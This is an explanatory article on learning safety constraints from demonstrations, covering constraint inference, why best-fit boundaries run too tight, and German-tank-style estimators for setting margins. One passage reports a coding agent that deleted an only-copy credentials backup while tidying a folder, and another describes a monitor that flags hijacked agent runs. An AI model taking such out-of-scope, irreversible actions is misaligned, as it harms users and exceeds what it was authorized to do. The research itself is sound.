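# How far beyond observed behavior should learned safety boundaries extend?

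## What is a safety boundary learned from behavior?

A safety boundary separates what a machine may do from what it must not do. Engineers usually write these boundaries by hand, such as a maximum torque for a robot's joint or a list of folders that a program may not touch. To learn a boundary instead, an algorithm infers from records of people or machines behaving acceptably what limit they were keeping to. Researchers call this constraint inference, or inverse constraint learning. Most work on it is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward.

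People learn safety boundaries from behavior because many limits are hard to write down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that should not break plates, whatever its job in the kitchen. A human helper would understand this without being told, but the robot's owner could easily forget to specify it and would have trouble stating it mathematically. Other limits change with circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes cars merging on a highway, where a short gap is fine in slow, dense traffic and good weather but dangerous at speed in bad weather. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) notes that drivers settle on an implicit speed limit and minimum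 gap by looking at the traffic, the weather and what other people do. A self-driving car meant to match them has to infer both by watching how they drive.

A boundary learner is trained on demonstrations, which are recorded examples of behavior assumed to have respected the limit. It usually gets no examples of violations, unlike a spam filter, which trains on both spam and ordinary mail and can draw its line between them. Violations are usually missing because someone would have to commit them. Recording a vehicle going dangerously fast, for example, requires somebody to drive it that fast. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) lists autonomous driving and warehouse operations among the settings where the lack of unsafe examples matters, and presents a method designed to need only safe demonstrations.

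### The warehouse vehicle

Suppose a vehicle that carries goods around a warehouse becomes unsafe above some speed, but nobody knows what that speed is. The warehouse has the top speed from each of ten recorded runs by drivers it trusts, and the highest is 8.0 km/h. An automatic controller is about to take over the driving. How fast should it be allowed to go?

The permissible region is all behavior that is actually allowed, whether or not anyone has demonstrated it. Here it runs from a standstill up to the unknown limit. The learned boundary is the edge of what the learner treats as allowed after seeing the ten runs. The margin is how far that boundary lies beyond the most extreme demonstration, so a boundary at 8.0 km/h has no margin and a boundary at 9.5 km/h has a margin of 1.5 km/h.

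Suppose the true limit is 10 km/h. If the learned boundary is 8.0 km/h, the controller cannot drive at 9 km/h on a long empty aisle, even though that is safe. This is a false block, where the boundary forbids permitted behavior. If the boundary is 11 km/h instead, the controller can take a corner at 10.5 km/h, and the load slides off. Allowing forbidden behavior in this way is a false permit. Neither mistake can be detected from the ten recordings, because every boundary at or above 8.0 km/h is consistent with all of them.

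Ten runs provide little evidence, which is a common problem in learning constraints. Both *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) start from the criticism that existing methods may need a great many demonstrations to recover a constraint accurately.

### The two errors in current systems

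Both errors occur in practice. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, gave several learning methods the same 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks. They measured each method's reward and its safety cost, which rises with every violation. The human demonstrator had a cost of zero on all four tasks. VICRL, a method that Liu and colleagues introduced with their 2022 benchmark, weighs many candidate constraints instead of settling on one. It was much too loose on a navigation task, where its cost was about 63, no better than the 57 to 61 that the same kind of learner scored with no constraint. On a button-pressing task, its cost was about 35, against more than 430 for the unconstrained learner, but its reward was −14, compared with the human's +14, and Papadopoulos and Vouros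 judged it too restrictive.

Scores like these mix the quality of the learned boundary with the quality of the driving. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison, because the form of the limit was known and only one number had to be recovered. A simulated walking robot had to keep its position on one axis from falling below −3.0. From one expert run, their method estimated the limit at −2.05, which forbids almost a full unit of permitted positions. An earlier method, which also learned from runs by less competent robots, estimated it at −3.99, which permits almost a full unit of forbidden positions. On a second robot with the same true limit, their method came within 0.02 of it, while the earlier one estimated −1.23, which is far too strict.

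Software agents have the same problem. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI programs that carry out jobs on a user's computer. In one test case, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are trash, and one of the others is an old backup with the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the trash and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files in the run the paper describes. Across paired scenarios, removing the passage that spelled out what the agent was authorized to do raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. These agents infer their limits from context rather than from demonstrations, so this is not constraint inference in the strict sense, but deleting the backup is still a false permit.

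*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) describes a monitor that is closer to the warehouse vehicle. The monitor learns the normal range of an AI agent's actions from earlier legitimate runs and flags whatever falls outside it. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that a user may ask for something harmless that no earlier run contained. On their larger test set, the better of two versions let through 96.4% of harmless runs and stopped 96.8% of the runs in which an attacker had hijacked the agent. However, its classifier trained on labeled attacks as well as legitimate behavior, and the warehouse has no comparable examples of what to block.

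### Distributions, samples and likelihood

To reason about the gap between 8.0 km/h and the true limit, we need the idea of a distribution, which describes how often each value occurs. For the vehicle, it gives the share of runs with a top speed between 5 and 6 km/h, between 6 and 7 km/h, and so on. The endpoint of a distribution is the largest value it can produce.

The ten recorded speeds are a sample from that distribution. They are independent if knowing the speed of one run would not help anyone predict the speed of another, once the distribution is known. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so if nine runs in ten stay under a certain speed, the chance that ten independent runs all stay under it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The independence assumption is easy to get wrong. Ten runs by the same driver on the same afternoon, with the same load, provide much less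 information than ten runs by different drivers over a year.

Likelihood reverses this reasoning by holding the data fixed and comparing how probable each candidate explanation would have made them. If drivers' top speeds are spread evenly between zero and some limit L, each speed in that range has a probability density (roughly, the probability per km/h) of 1/L, and the likelihood for ten independent runs is (1/L)¹⁰. A limit of 9 km/h has about 18 times the likelihood of a limit of 12 km/h, since (12/9)¹⁰ is about 17.8. A limit of 7 km/h has a likelihood of zero, because one of the drivers went faster than that. The candidate with the highest likelihood is the maximum likelihood estimate. For evenly spread data, it equals the largest value in the sample, as a worked solution in MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.05 Problem Set 6, Spring 2022 Solutions* (2022) shows.

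A high likelihood means only that the candidate would have made these recordings less surprising, not that the candidate is probably true. The factor of 18 also depends on the assumption of an even spread, which no one observed in the warehouse.

### Rewards and constraints

A list of top speeds doesn't show what the drivers were trying to do. Work on constraint inference includes their goal by using a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step, the system is in some state (for the vehicle, its position, speed and load) and takes an action, such as accelerating or braking. The action leads to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. Each step also gives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. For example, the vehicle might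 get more reward for delivering its goods sooner. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest total reward.

A constraint adds a second number to each step, a cost, together with a threshold that the total cost may not exceed. In the notation that Liu and colleagues use in their survey, and leaving aside a technical term that encourages varied behavior, the problem is to choose a policy that will

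maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

Here r is the reward and c the cost of taking action a in state s at time t. E is the average over many runs, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. If the threshold ε is the lowest possible cost, often zero, the constraint is hard and no run may break it. A larger ε makes the constraint soft, so an occasional costly run is acceptable if the average stays under the threshold. The vehicle's speed limit is a hard constraint because ε is zero and the cost is 1 at any step above the limit and 0 otherwise.

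Constraint inference works backwards from a known reward and a set of demonstrations to the constraint. The intuition, as Kim and colleagues describe it, is that an action was probably forbidden if the expert could have earned more reward by taking it but didn't. Knowing the reward matters a lot, because a driver who never goes above 8 km/h may be obeying a limit or may just dislike going fast, and the recordings would look the same in both cases. Most methods take the reward as given, which rules out the second explanation by assumption.

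### Three questions about one boundary

It is easy to confuse three questions about the vehicle: where the true limit lies, where the drivers' observed behavior ends, and what share of future permitted behavior a given boundary will allow.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose the true limit is 12 km/h, but the aisles are short and the drivers careful, so none of them would ever exceed 9 km/h, however long recording continued. The endpoint is then 9 km/h. If 95 runs in 100 stay at or below 8 km/h, a boundary at 8 km/h has a coverage of 95%, where coverage is the share of future permitted behavior that falls inside the boundary. This boundary could fairly be described as 4 km/h too low compared with the limit, 1 km/h too low compared with the endpoint, or set where it will interfere with one run in twenty.

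A thousand more runs would bring the highest recorded speed close to 9 km/h and give a good estimate of the coverage, but they wouldn't help distinguish a limit of 10 from a limit of 12. Kim and colleagues point out more generally that there is no clear way to choose between two constraints that differ only in places the expert never goes. Inferring the limit from the endpoint requires the further assumption that the limit was binding, meaning that the drivers would have done better by going faster and the limit stopped them. This is hard to check outside a simulator. Nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers obey, so Liu and colleagues built their benchmark by setting their own limits and training artificial experts to respect them.

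The 95% coverage figure applies only to future runs that resemble the recorded ones. If the new controller tends to drive faster than the human drivers did, it will run into the boundary in much more than 5% of runs. Coverage also counts only false blocks, so a boundary at 50 km/h would have 100% coverage but be useless for safety.

These questions require different statistical tools. Endpoint estimation and extreme value theory (the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample) are used to estimate where behavior ends. A tolerance limit is computed from a sample so that, with a stated confidence, it will allow at least a stated share of future behavior. Constraint inference that uses the reward is meant to recover the true limit, and it does so only if its assumptions about the demonstrators hold. A guarantee of one kind does not imply another. For example, even a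 correctly computed tolerance limit of 9 km/h would not show whether the vehicle is safe at 9 km/h.

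## Why is the boundary that fits the demonstrations best usually too tight?

Maximum likelihood puts the vehicle's limit at 8.0 km/h, the highest speed in the recordings, with no margin at all. For n independent runs with top speeds spread evenly up to an unknown limit L, the likelihood of L is

L⁻ⁿ if L ≥ m, and 0 if L < m

where m is the sample maximum, the largest of the recorded speeds. Above m the likelihood falls as L grows, because a wider range leaves less density for the speeds that drivers did reach, so the peak is at m itself.

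With ten runs and a sample maximum of 8.0 km/h, the best-fitting limit is 8 km/h. A limit of 9 km/h has 31% of its likelihood, and a limit of 10 km/h has 11%. If the true limit is 10 km/h, the best fit is 2 km/h too low. As long as every driver kept to the limit, the best fit cannot be too high, because the sample maximum cannot exceed the true limit. The maximum will almost always be below the limit, though the gap tends to shrink with more runs.

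The same result holds when speeds aren't spread evenly, as long as the limit acts as a cut-off. Suppose a limit removes everything above L from the distribution of speeds that drivers would follow without one, and scales up the rest so that it still adds to 1. If F(L) is the share of unrestricted driving at or below L, the scaling divides the density of each recorded speed by F(L), so the likelihood is proportional to F(L)⁻ⁿ. F(L) can't fall as L rises, so no limit fits better than m. If drivers instead slowed down well before reaching the limit, a model that allowed for this could have its best fit above m.

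### Maximum likelihood constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this reasoning from single numbers to whole tasks. They start with a nominal model, a Markov decision process that has the right reward but lacks the unknown constraints. A demonstration is a trajectory through it, meaning a sequence of states and actions. Their model of the demonstrator, which comes from earlier work on learning rewards, is called maximum entropy because it assumes as little as possible beyond a preference for reward. It gives each feasible trajectory ξ the probability

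P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z

R(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory. β measures how closely the demonstrator pursues reward. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach optimal. Scobee and Sastry absorb β into the reward, so it doesn't appear in the later formulas. Z, the partition function, is the sum of e^R over all feasible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to 1.

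A constraint C is a set of states and actions that are off limits. Adding it to the model makes some trajectories impossible, so the partition function shrinks to Z(C), the sum of e^R over the trajectories that remain. For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood of C is the product of their e^R values divided by Z(C)ᴺ, or zero if C rules out any of them. The rewards and demonstrations are given, so the numerator is the same for every candidate. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the best constraint as the feasible one with the smallest Z, which removes as much probability as possible from the nominal model without excluding a demonstration. Scobee and Sastry also assume that all candidates were equally probable beforehand, so the constraint with the highest likelihood is the most probable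 one.

In a simplified version of the warehouse example, the vehicle can cross the building at 2, 6, 8, 10 or 12 km/h. Faster trips earn a higher reward R, with e^R equal to 0.1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 respectively. All ten recorded trips were at 6 or 8 km/h.

| Forbidden speeds (km/h) | Z | Likelihood compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.1 | |
| 12 | 7.1 | about 1,900 times higher |
| 12 and 10 | 3.1 | about 4,000 times higher |
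| 12, 10 and 2 | 3.0 | about 1.4 times higher |

The first two steps make sense. Drivers who wanted the reward would often have gone at 10 or 12 km/h if they could, so ten trips without either speed are good evidence of a limit. The last step forbids driving at 2 km/h, which is safe. The drivers avoided that speed only because it is slow, but forbidding it still raises the likelihood, because forbidding any unused speed removes its contribution to Z.

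The same is true of every state and action that the demonstrations happen to miss. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any combination of states and actions can be a candidate constraint, the one that fits best is always the most restrictive, which forbids everything not demonstrated. Kim and colleagues warn that such a constraint is likely to work poorly on a new task because it forbids more than unsafe behavior. Their remedy is to pool demonstrations from several tasks, so that less behavior is left undemonstrated.

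### How the remedies set the margin

Scobee and Sastry discuss several ways to avoid this trivial solution. Choosing any of them is implicitly a decision about how far the boundary should lie from the data.

One way to avoid too tight a boundary is to restrict the candidates to a library of plausible constraints. If the warehouse's library contains limits of 5, 10 and 15 km/h, the best fit to the ten recordings is 10, because 5 excludes a demonstration and 15 has a larger Z. If it contains 6, 9 and 12 km/h, the best fit is 9. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the margin above the fastest recorded speed, 2 km/h or 1 km/h, comes entirely from the spacing of the library.

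Another is to penalize large constraints. In the version given in the survey by Liu and colleagues, a tunable number α sets the trade-off between how much probability a constraint removes and how large it is. In one dimension, this may not produce a moderate margin. Suppose the vehicle can physically reach 16 km/h and the nominal model spreads speeds evenly. Forbidding any 1 km/h band above 8 then removes a sixteenth of the probability and adds the same penalty. Either all of these bands are worth forbidding or none are, so the boundary is at 8 or 16 depending on α, and no value of α singles out 10. Scobee and Sastry objected instead that the number of combinations to consider grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and features, which may make the problem intractable.

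They chose a greedy algorithm instead. It starts with no constraints and adds them one at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature (a property of the situation, such as carrying a load). For each candidate, the algorithm calculates what share of the trajectories in the current model would touch it. It discards any candidate that a demonstration touches, adds the remaining one with the largest share, and recalculates. This doesn't always find the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry proved that after any number of steps, the chosen constraints remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

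The algorithm's stopping rule keeps it from forbidding everything. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of trajectories is from the demonstrated one. The algorithm stops when the next constraint would reduce the divergence by no more than a chosen threshold. In this model, the reduction equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of Z before the step to Z after it. With a threshold of d, the algorithm therefore adds a constraint only if it removes more than 1 − e⁻ᵈ of the remaining probability. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their main results, which corresponds to 9.5%. In the five-speed example, the three reductions are 0.75, 0.83 and 0.03, so the algorithm would correctly forbid 12 and 10 km/h and allow 2 km/h.

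But the share that a candidate removes depends on how finely the behavior is divided. Suppose the probability is again spread evenly up to 16 km/h, and the recorded top speeds cover the whole range below 8. If the candidates are bands 2 km/h wide, each empty band holds at least 12.5% of the probability, and the algorithm forbids everything above 8. If they are 1 km/h wide, each holds 6.25%, so the algorithm stops at once and allows speeds up to 16. Stocking and colleagues noticed a related problem, that larger regions can explain away more of a demonstrator's odd behavior, and they advise making all candidates the same size. This makes the comparison between candidates fair, but someone still has to choose the size.

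The stopping rule also ignores the number of demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry designed it that way because the raw probability of a dataset depends on how many demonstrations it contains. As a result, the same threshold can be too lax for a small sample and too strict for a large one. If a permitted state lies on 15% of trajectories, ten demonstrations will all miss it about 20% of the time, and it then passes the 9.5% test and becomes a false block. With a hundred demonstrations, the rule can miss a state that is forbidden. If that state would lie on 5% of trajectories when permitted, all hundred would miss it only 0.6% of the time, so its absence is strong evidence that it is forbidden. Yet the algorithm leaves it allowed unless other constraints raise its share.

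### Results on a grid and with people

Scobee and Sastry's experiments show both errors. In the first experiment, a simulated agent crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions, with more reward for shorter paths. The true constraints ruled out certain cells, one or more directions of movement, and any cell with a particular feature. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified constraints of all three types.

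The algorithm also missed some true constraints, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner has almost no reason to make that move, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising, and forbidding it would have removed very little probability. Although the best fit is usually too tight, constraint inference with a stopping threshold can also leave forbidden behavior allowed. The omission does little harm while the learner has the same goal as the demonstrator, but it would matter a lot if the learner's goal were in the top-left corner.

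Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten independent samples per setting. The share of inferred constraints that were not real rose as the threshold fell and dropped as demonstrations were added. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the data extremely closely even though many of its constraints were false. A good fit to the recordings is therefore poor evidence that the boundary is in the right place, at least with a sample as small as the warehouse's.

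The second experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and estimated the nominal reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, although the ones it marked made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares that were clear. A lower threshold might have marked more of the obstacle, but at the risk of marking more clear squares, so adjusting the threshold could not be counted on to reduce both errors.

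McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the method to tasks in which an action can have more than one outcome. Their constraints can cap the risk of entering a state instead of banning it. They proved that the best-fitting cap is the lowest one that excludes no demonstration. Apart from a technical minimum, this cap is the greatest risk the expert took in the recordings, so it is again a sample maximum. In a test with 100 simulated demonstrations, the fifth constraint their algorithm added was real, but the sixth was a mistake at the edge of the demonstrated area, and real constraints farther out went undetected.

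### Neural versions and recent work

Listing every state and action is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles and speeds. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) kept Scobee and Sastry's likelihood but replaced the list with a neural network that rates each state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). They expected the network to overfit a limited set of demonstrations, so they added another form of the size penalty, a term that pushes its ratings toward 1.

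Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot and transferred it to two others, one with a different body and one with two legs disabled. Robots trained with this constraint performed as well as experts. Two simpler methods produced constraints that the new robots never violated, but those robots earned less reward than robots trained without a constraint. Anwar and colleagues concluded that the simpler methods had forbidden too much.

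In the 2022 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, however, size penalties had limited effect on four 7-by-7 grids where the true constraints were known. The learned forbidden region was larger than the true one in most settings, yet most of the methods still learned to behave much like the expert. Forbidding too much may not hurt performance on the task that supplied the demonstrations, so the error is easy to miss until the task changes.

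The same benchmark also contains many cases of the opposite error, where the boundary is too loose. On five simulated robots, agents trained with the neural maximum entropy method broke the true constraint in 0% to 88% of test runs. Some of these violations may come from poor training of the agents rather than from the boundary, but the higher rates suggest that the method does not always err on the side of caution.

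The problem still appears in work from 2025 and 2026. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains its constraint as a classifier that separates the states the expert visited from those the learner visits. This objective favors forbidding any state that only the learner reaches, even if it is safe. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) returned to grids and the greedy search, with some demonstrators who liked walking on grass and others who liked rocks, none of whom could enter water. From 20 demonstrations, their algorithm correctly forbade the water tiles, but it also forbade several harmless tiles that nobody had visited. Over 50 repetitions, an average of 13% of the tiles it forbade were permitted, and it missed about 4.5% of the forbidden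 ones.

Shah and colleagues call the choice of threshold arguably the most critical step in using their method, and cite an effective range of 0.01 to 2. For a single type of demonstrator, a constraint might therefore need to remove as little as 1% of the remaining probability or as much as 86%. This range gives an engineer very little guidance on where to put a boundary.

A learned forbidden region can also be larger than the true one for a reason unrelated to sample size. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues, with theory and experiments, that constraint inference recovers the backward reachable tube, which includes both the failure states and the states from which failure is no longer avoidable. A vehicle one meter from a wall and moving too fast to stop hasn't hit anything yet, but a good driver would never be there. Forbidding that state is correct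 for this vehicle, though it could be a false block for one with better brakes.

Some researchers now make the boundary tight on purpose. Papadopoulos and Vouros design their learner to value actions in undemonstrated states less, on average, than demonstrated ones, so that it seldom strays far from what the expert did. Others fix the size of the forbidden region directly. Zhang and colleagues compared methods that scored positions on different scales, so they labeled the highest-scoring 15% of positions in each of four simulated mazes as unsafe. This rule set the forbidden region's total area, and the demonstrations influenced where it lay. Zhang and colleagues then measured how well each learned map overlapped the true one, dividing the area both marked unsafe by the area either marked unsafe. Their method averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for the main earlier method.

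## How far should the limit move if behavior is spread evenly up to it?

If drivers' top speeds are spread evenly between zero and the limit, the highest recorded speed falls short of the limit by a predictable amount, and a simple formula corrects for it. This assumption is strong, and it fails if drivers ease off as they approach the limit, but it allows exact answers.

For a single run, the probability of a top speed at or below x is x/L, where L is the limit. The highest of n independent runs is at or below x only if every run is, so

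P(highest speed ≤ x) = (x/L)ⁿ

The probability density is the rate at which this grows with x, which is nxⁿ⁻¹/Lⁿ. Weighting each speed by its density and adding up from 0 to L gives the average:

E[highest speed] = ∫₀ᴸ x · (nxⁿ⁻¹/Lⁿ) dx = L · n/(n + 1)

The average shortfall is therefore L/(n + 1). With a limit of 10 km/h, the highest of ten speeds would average 9.1 km/h. The warehouse's maximum of 8.0 km/h would then be low, since the chance of a maximum that low or lower is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

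The n + 1 has an intuitive explanation. Ten speeds divide the range from zero to the limit into eleven gaps, which have the same length on average if the speeds are spread evenly. Ten of the gaps lie below the highest recorded speed, and their average length is m/n, or 0.8 km/h. The eleventh lies between that speed and the limit, and a natural guess for its length is also m/n. This puts the limit at m + m/n = m(1 + 1/n), or 8.8 km/h. The correction is right on average, because multiplying the average maximum by (n + 1)/n gives exactly L.

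### The German tank problem

Statisticians call this the German tank problem. In early 1943, the Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy in London began estimating German arms production from the markings on captured equipment, starting with tires and moving on to tanks, trucks, guns, flying bombs and rockets (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947, *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*). If a factory numbers its tanks from 1 to N and the captured tanks are a random sample, their serial numbers are spread evenly up to N, the unknown limit.

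The formula changes slightly for serial numbers because they are whole numbers. *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) derives the best estimate of N as m(1 + 1/n) − 1, where n is the number of captured tanks and m is the highest serial number. Suppose an army captures four tanks numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. The 56 unseen numbers below 60 lie in four gaps, which hold 14 each on average. Adding one more gap of 14 to the maximum gives an estimate of 74 tanks, which matches the formula.

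The real tank numbers had gaps, because the Germans allotted chassis numbers in blocks of a hundred and often left the end of a block unused when they changed models. The analysts detected the gaps from the last two digits. For the Mark II tank, 42% of the sampled numbers fell in the lowest quarter of a block and only 10% in the highest, so the analysts estimated how full the blocks were and adjusted the totals. Gearbox numbers were easier to use, because they ran in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank.

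Ruggles and Brodie compared the resulting estimates of monthly tank production with what Allied intelligence agencies had believed in August 1942 and with German records that became available after the war.

| Month | Tanks built, from German records | Estimated from serial numbers | Believed by intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
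| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The estimate for June 1940 was 39% too high, and the other two were 10% and 4% too low. All three were much more accurate than the intelligence estimates, which were four to eight times too high. A popular version of the story, in which the statisticians estimated 246 tanks a month and the true figure was 245, does not appear in Ruggles and Brodie's account.

*The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) calls the assumption of random sampling tenuous for captured tanks, but notes how well the estimates did. The assumption failed badly for the V-2 rocket. The first report put production at 670 or more, but the Germans had made 1,900. Many early rockets had a separate series of numbers and were used in tests, never fired at England or Belgium, where the Allies collected their sample. No correction based on the highest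 number in a sample can account for items that could not have been sampled.

### Four rules for the vehicle

There are at least three good alternatives to the gap formula for turning a sample maximum into a limit. For ten runs with a maximum of 8.0 km/h, they give limits ranging from 8.0 to 10.8 km/h.

The maximum likelihood estimate is 8.0 km/h. Of the four rules, only this one can never put the boundary above the true limit. However, Largey and Spencer (1996), in *Estimation of the parameter in the discrete "Taxi" problem*, note that it has a high mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) in large samples. Under even spread, this error approaches twice that of the gap formula as the sample grows.

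The gap formula, which gives 8.8 km/h here, is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true limit over many samples. Doubling the average speed is also unbiased, since evenly spread speeds average half the limit, but it is much less precise. With 20 observations, its standard deviation (a measure of typical error) is 12.9% of the limit, compared with 4.8% for the gap formula (France, 2026, *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*). No unbiased rule has a smaller standard deviation than the gap formula. If being unbiased doesn't matter, multiplying m by (n + 2)/(n + 1) gives the lowest mean squared error of any multiple of m and lowers the boundary slightly, to 8.73 km/h.

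The statistician Roy Geary proposed a rule whose estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Conniffe (1996) shows in *More about Geary and the "Taxi" problem* that this is equivalent to treating the observed maximum as the median of its own distribution. Setting (m/L)ⁿ equal to 1/2 and solving for L gives m · 2^(1/n), or about 8.57 km/h. Geary's rule does best by a standard that the statistician E. J. G. Pitman suggested in 1937, under which one estimator beats another if it lands closer to the truth more than half the time. Yoo (1993) examines this standard in *On Pitman domination*. With ten runs, Geary's rule is closer to the truth than the unbiased rule in 56% of samples.

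An upper confidence limit instead shows how high the true limit, L, could plausibly be. If L were very high, ten runs would be unlikely to all stay at or below 8.0 km/h. Setting that probability, (m/L)ⁿ, to 5% gives L = m · 20^(1/n), or about 10.8 km/h. A limit calculated this way is at or above the true one in 95% of samples.

Ruggles and Brodie applied similar reasoning to the rubber-tired wheels of a Panther tank. Among about 20 tires from one manufacturer, the highest mold number was 77 and the average gap between numbers was about 3, so they estimated that the plant had 80 molds. They put the chance that the true number was less than 10% above their estimate at 13 in 14. If the plant had 88 molds, the chance that 20 tires would all have numbers of 77 or below is (77/88)²⁰, or about 1 in 14. From this and similar counts at other plants, they estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers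 a month in February 1944, when the true figure was 276.

### Unbiased does not mean safe

To use any of these estimates as the vehicle's boundary, the warehouse needs to know how often the rule would put the boundary above the true limit. All four rules multiply the maximum by some factor c. The result is too high whenever the maximum is more than L/c, which has probability 1 − (1/c)ⁿ. For the unbiased rule, this is

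1 − (n/(n + 1))ⁿ

With ten runs, the probability of overshoot is 61%. It rises toward 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as the number of runs grows. More runs therefore make overshoot slightly more frequent, but they also make it smaller.

| Rule | Boundary for ten runs with m = 8.0 | Chance of exceeding the true limit | Highest possible boundary if the limit is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8.00 | 0% | 10.0 |
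| Geary's | 8.57 | 50% | 10.7 |
| Unbiased | 8.80 | 61% | 11.0 |
| 95% upper limit | 10.79 | 95% | 13.5 |

A rule can be right on average and still set the limit too high in most samples if its errors on the low side are rarer but larger. With a true limit of 10 km/h, the unbiased rule is too low in 39% of samples, by an average of 0.91 km/h, and too high in the other 61%, by an average of 0.57 km/h. These errors cancel out on average, but a limit set too low in one warehouse doesn't protect a driver who takes a corner too fast in another.

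Since the sample maximum can't exceed the limit, the unbiased rule can overshoot the limit by at most 10% with ten runs, or 1% with a hundred. The recordings can't show whether a vehicle can safely go 10% over its limit, which depends on its brakes and load.

The 95% upper limit is the easiest of the four to misuse, because 95% confidence sounds like a safety guarantee. If the vehicle uses it as the boundary, there is a 95% chance that the boundary is too high. To have a 95% chance of staying at or below the true limit, the boundary has to be m · (1/0.95)^(1/n), or 8.04 km/h, which leaves a margin of only 0.04 km/h. Accepting a 20% chance of exceeding the true limit increases the margin only to 0.18 km/h. When behavior is spread evenly, the observed maximum often lies very close to the true limit, so almost any useful margin carries a substantial risk of a false permit. The acceptable risk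 depends on how harmful false permits are compared with false blocks.

An upper limit can be the cautious choice in a different task. France describes a drone that searches for the source of a smell and must decide when it has arrived. The software treats each sensor reading like a serial number and calculates an upper limit for the concentration at the source. The drone may land only if its current reading is close to that limit, so a high estimate keeps it searching, whereas the same formula would let the warehouse vehicle drive faster. In France's worked example, with a 97.5% upper limit and a tolerance of 25%, the drone needs at least 17 readings before it can land.

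### The probability that the limit is higher

The 61% describes how the unbiased rule performs over many samples of ten runs. It isn't necessarily the probability that 8.8 km/h is too fast in this warehouse, given that its ten runs reached 8.0. Bayesian statistics calculates that probability by starting with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible limits before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the probabilities after seeing the data.

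A common choice is a prior proportional to 1/L. It treats every doubling alike, so a limit between 5 and 10 km/h is as probable beforehand as one between 10 and 20, and it gives the same answer in km/h as in miles per hour. The likelihood is L⁻ⁿ for any limit of at least m, so the posterior is proportional to L⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. The share of the posterior above a speed t is

P(limit > t) = (m/t)ⁿ for t ≥ m

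This gives a 31% chance that the warehouse's limit is above 9 km/h, an 11% chance that it is above 10 and a 2% chance that it is above 12. The first two figures match the relative likelihoods of limits of exactly 9 and 10 km/h only because the prior is 1/L.

Several of the earlier rules reappear as summaries of this posterior. *Bayesian inference of a uniform distribution* (Minka, 2001) shows that the posterior peaks at m and has its median at m · 2^(1/n), which is Geary's rule. Its mean is m · n/(n − 1), or 8.89 km/h. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2026) uses the factor n/(n − 1) for the tank problem instead of (n + 1)/n. The limit again has a 5% chance of exceeding 10.8 km/h. With this prior, a boundary of 8.8 km/h does have a 61% chance of being too high.

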